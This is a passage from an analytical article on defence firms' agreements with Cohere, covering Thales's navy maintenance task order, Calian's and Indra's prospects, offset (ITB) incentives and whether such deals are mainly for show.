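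Carney announced on 27 May that Saab was the preferred supplier. In September the government reached a preliminary agreement on six aircraft, which Saab would build in Canada with Bombardier (Leblanc, 2026, *Ottawa signs preliminary deal with Swedish firm Saab for 6 GlobalEye aircraft*). The terms are not binding. The opposition Conservatives asked the auditor general and the parliamentary budget officer to examine whether the government followed the proper process in choosing Saab (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Ottawa takes next step in negotiations on possible GlobalEye purchase from Saab*). Saab is now likely to get the order, but it would still have to decide whether to buy anything from Cohere.

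### How Thales got a task order

Thales, a French defence group, was already maintaining Canadian naval ships when it signed with Cohere. In 2017 it won a C$800 million contract, which could grow to C$5.2 billion, to maintain Arctic and offshore patrol ships and joint support ships. In 2023 a joint venture of its Canadian and Australian subsidiaries won a C$450 million contract for smaller warships and auxiliary vessels. The two contracts cover more than 100 vessels.

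Thales Canada and Cohere announced a partnership on 8 December 2025 to use AI agents in ship support and do joint research on other defence uses. In the announcement, which Canadian Defence Review published, Thales presented the deal as an example of its support for the ITB policy. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI*, reported that Thales had met most of its obligations but still owed about C$21.3 million. Thales planned to count its contract with Cohere towards that amount. It did not disclose the contract's value, but a C$5 million contract, for example, would cover a little under a quarter of what it owed.

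Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said in December 2025 that the system would analyse "complex naval environments in real time". Thales announced a more modest task on 6 October 2026. Under the 2017 contract, known as AJISS, Thales and Cohere will bring agentic AI into the navy's maintenance and support work for the first time. The agents will automate some support functions, coordinate workflows and help with routine activities under human supervision.

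Thales did not describe a particular job, but if a patrol ship in the Arctic reported a leaking pump, for example, an agent could find the right page of the manual, check which depot has a new seal and draft a work order for the next port. A maintenance officer would check the draft and approve it. Zhang said the software could also work in disconnected environments, which would be useful on a ship without a reliable connection.

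According to Hemmadi, the navy's plans showed that it was already looking for technology to schedule preventive maintenance, get parts to the right place and train repair workers. The ITB policy may therefore explain why Thales chose Cohere as its partner, but not why the navy ordered the work.

Thales didn't disclose the price, the delivery date, the number of ships or how much of the money would go to Cohere. The order is good evidence that the navy wants to try Cohere's technology, but Thales announced it before delivering the system, so it doesn't yet show that the technology works on ships.

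### What the May agreements lack

The contract was probably Thales's greatest advantage. A supplier and a navy with a contract in force have usually settled the general rules on payment, liability and security. The navy could also add a task without starting a new competition. Calian has many military contracts too, including most of its C$1.2 billion defence backlog, and Indra is one of Spain's main defence suppliers. But neither company has linked its Cohere agreement to any of those contracts.

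Thales could also name the navy as the user. The people who maintain the navy's ships can provide old work orders, try the software and report its mistakes. Calian refers to "the Canadian military" and "allied forces", but no specific group has agreed to help in this way. A training school that agreed to a three-month trial would be more useful to Calian than another partner company.

The navy's task is also narrower than mission planning. If an agent orders the wrong seal, someone will notice when it arrives, and the navy can compare the number of wrong parts and days lost with the year before. Calian will have a harder time showing that North improves planning, because a poor mission plan may succeed by luck and a good one may fail. Thales mentions faster operational planning only as something AI could support later, while Calian and Indra have put it near the start of their plans.

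Calian and Indra have also had less time than Thales, which announced a task order ten months after its agreement, even though it already had the contract. At the same pace, Calian and Indra would announce their first orders in March 2027. The lack of an order by early December 2026 is therefore not a sign that either agreement has failed.

### Calian's route to a sale

Calian began preparing for this market before it signed with Cohere. On 26 January 2026 it announced an initiative to speed up the development of Canadian C5ISRT (command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting) systems. Calian runs the initiative through Calian VENTURES, its arm for working with smaller firms.

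Calian (2026) listed sources of funding in its February results: capital from VENTURES, joint development with small and medium-sized firms, regional investment agencies and federal programmes. It gave no total or breakdown by source there, so Calian could be risking a lot of its own money or mainly helping small firms apply for public funds.

According to Hemmadi, Calian is also setting up labs where it will develop technology with smaller companies in areas such as communications, intelligence and targeting. The Cohere agreement does not mention targeting, but it offers Cohere's AI to companies that work with VENTURES. If one of them used North in a targeting project, the software would be closer to weapons than Calian's May announcement suggests.

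ATHORA, the software layer that Calian showed at CANSEC, has an open architecture, so other suppliers can connect their products to it. SpaceQ reported that Calian hopes this will make the forces less dependent on any one vendor. The open architecture could help Cohere, because North might use ATHORA to get data from radios and sensors that Cohere has never worked with, but it could also make it easier for an army that disliked North to replace it with a rival product.

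Calian could follow Thales's example and add North to a training contract it already holds. It could also sell a package of ATHORA, North and smaller firms' products to a foreign contractor that owes Canada business under the ITB policy. The extra credit for working with small companies would make the package more attractive. But Ottawa is setting up its own "concierge service" to guide defence firms of all sizes through procurement and support programmes, so some small companies may decide they don't need Calian to reach the military.

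Selling North directly to the armed forces might bring in little revenue. CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, a federal contract notice, lists a price of C$965,790 for 12 months from 31 March 2026. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, reported that up to 1,400 public servants in that department would use North, which would be about C$690 per person if all of them did.

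At that price, North would cost about C$1.4 million a year for 2,000 staff officers, or less than 0.2 per cent of Calian's annual revenue. Installing it on a classified network and connecting it to military records would cost more, and that work would probably bring in most of what Calian earned from the contract. Even so, the contract could be far too small to trigger the ITB policy, and investors might hardly notice it.

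### Indra and Spain's modernisation programmes

For Indra, the most obvious source of money is Spain's Special Modernisation Programmes, through which the state buys major new equipment for its armed forces. In many of them, the industry ministry gives the contractor interest-free loans during development, which the contractor repays as the defence ministry pays for deliveries. The contractor can therefore work on a new system for years before delivering it.

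Indra's AI partner for these programmes is not Cohere but Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company with which Cohere signed a separate memorandum in May. Multiverse Computing (2025) announced a memorandum with Indra in October 2025 to develop efficient AI models for military equipment with tight limits on size, weight and power. Indra contributes IndraMind and its supercomputing, and Multiverse its methods for compressing models, which it says cut computing and energy costs by more than half.

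Multiverse and Indra had worked together before. Almost two years earlier, Multiverse had won recognition for signals intelligence in an Indra competition for small Spanish companies that might join Europe's future combat air system, so it knew Indra's defence business. Multiverse's memorandum with Indra names the public programmes that might fund the work. Cohere's memorandum with Indra mentions multinational exercises and operations but no purchasing programme.

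Multiverse could become a rival to Cohere inside IndraMind. It is based in San Sebastián, so the Spanish forces could use its technology without relying on a Canadian supplier, and it publishes its own open model. It could also compress Command A+ for Indra without Cohere's help, since the licence allows anyone to change the model. Or the three companies could divide the work, with Cohere supplying a model, Multiverse compressing it and Indra running it. Their memoranda with one another would fit such a plan, though the companies haven't described one.

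Indra said in October 2025 that it had more than 1,000 collaborators and expected to add about 200 suppliers and industrial partners for the modernisation programmes. Cohere is therefore one small part of a large network. Being Canadian may be less of an obstacle for Cohere than it was, because in 2026 Canada became the first non-European country to join Security Action for Europe (SAFE), the European Union's loan programme for defence purchases. Canadian suppliers can now take a larger part in SAFE-financed purchases, but each government still decides what to buy.

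### Are the agreements just for show?

A sceptic could argue that companies sign with Cohere mainly to make their bids look Canadian. The submarine competition is the best evidence for this. The Korea Times' *Hanwha signs 5 MOUs with Canadian firms to boost submarine project odds* (2026) states the motive in its headline. Hanwha eventually had agreements with more than 70 Canadian companies, universities and other organisations, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Hanwha Ocean expands Canadian industrial partnerships*, and promised large economic benefits if Canada chose its submarine. In June, Penrose's *The art of the deal* (2026) described both bidders as signing "partnership promises across the country".

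Cohere's involvement probably made little difference to the result. Both submarine bidders had signed with Cohere, so neither could stand out that way unless it offered Cohere much more work than the other did. Saab could point to a far larger Canadian contribution, since Bombardier makes the aircraft that the GlobalEye is built on. Saab also offered to build, maintain and upgrade the aircraft with Canadian partners. A bidder might still sign with Cohere because being the only one without an agreement would look odd.

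An agreement that helps a bid can also lead to useful work. Canada's first new submarines are due in 2034, when Command A+ will be eight years old. It is too early for TKMS to choose a language model for them, so research and prototypes are a sensible start. Thales openly used its agreement with Cohere to meet its ITB obligations, and the navy still ordered work from it.

Cohere's civil business with Ottawa also started with trials. Its first publicly known federal contract came within six months of the August 2025 memorandum announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Hemmadi's *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (2026), it was a small contract for the government's internal AI assistant. The innovation department's contract for North began at the end of March,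 a little over seven months after the memorandum.

These examples show that an exploratory agreement can lead to a sale, but not that it usually does. The government signed its memorandum and later became the customer, and Thales already had a customer under contract. Hanwha had neither advantage, and its memorandum lost its main purpose in Canada when TKMS won. The memorandum will still have had a practical use if Hanwha now uses Cohere's models in its Korean shipyard. If TKMS drops Cohere after signing its own contract, the sceptics will have been right about that agreement too.

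The criticism fits Calian and Indra less well, because neither has linked its agreement to a particular bid. They may still have wanted to impress others, such as Calian's shareholders, who were a natural audience for a deal with a well-known AI company. Hemmadi noted that Calian had recently settled with an activist investor and was trying to present itself as the company that would bring innovation to Canada's defence spending.

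Critics can also accuse Ottawa of favouring one supplier. The federal government owns part of Cohere, promotes it abroad and buys from it. The Logic reported that Cohere has also had a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The innovation department bought North without a competition, giving "exclusive rights" as the official reason. That is a weak reason for not comparing North with other products, because Cohere's competitors also have exclusive rights to sell their own software.

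However, the contract was worth less than C$1 million, and many public servants also have access to Microsoft's Copilot, so Cohere is far from having a monopoly. The government also did not need to tell Thales or Saab to choose Cohere. Canada has few companies that develop large language models, so a general preference for Canadian AI in practice favours Cohere. Ottawa can openly defend that preference as a compromise needed to keep the technology in the country.

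The armed forces could end up with a worse product if contractors chose Cohere to please the government and nobody checked whether another product worked better. The navy could guard against this fairly cheaply in the Thales project. It could give North and one rival the same few hundred old maintenance requests, have its own technicians mark the results without knowing which system produced them, and publish the outcome.
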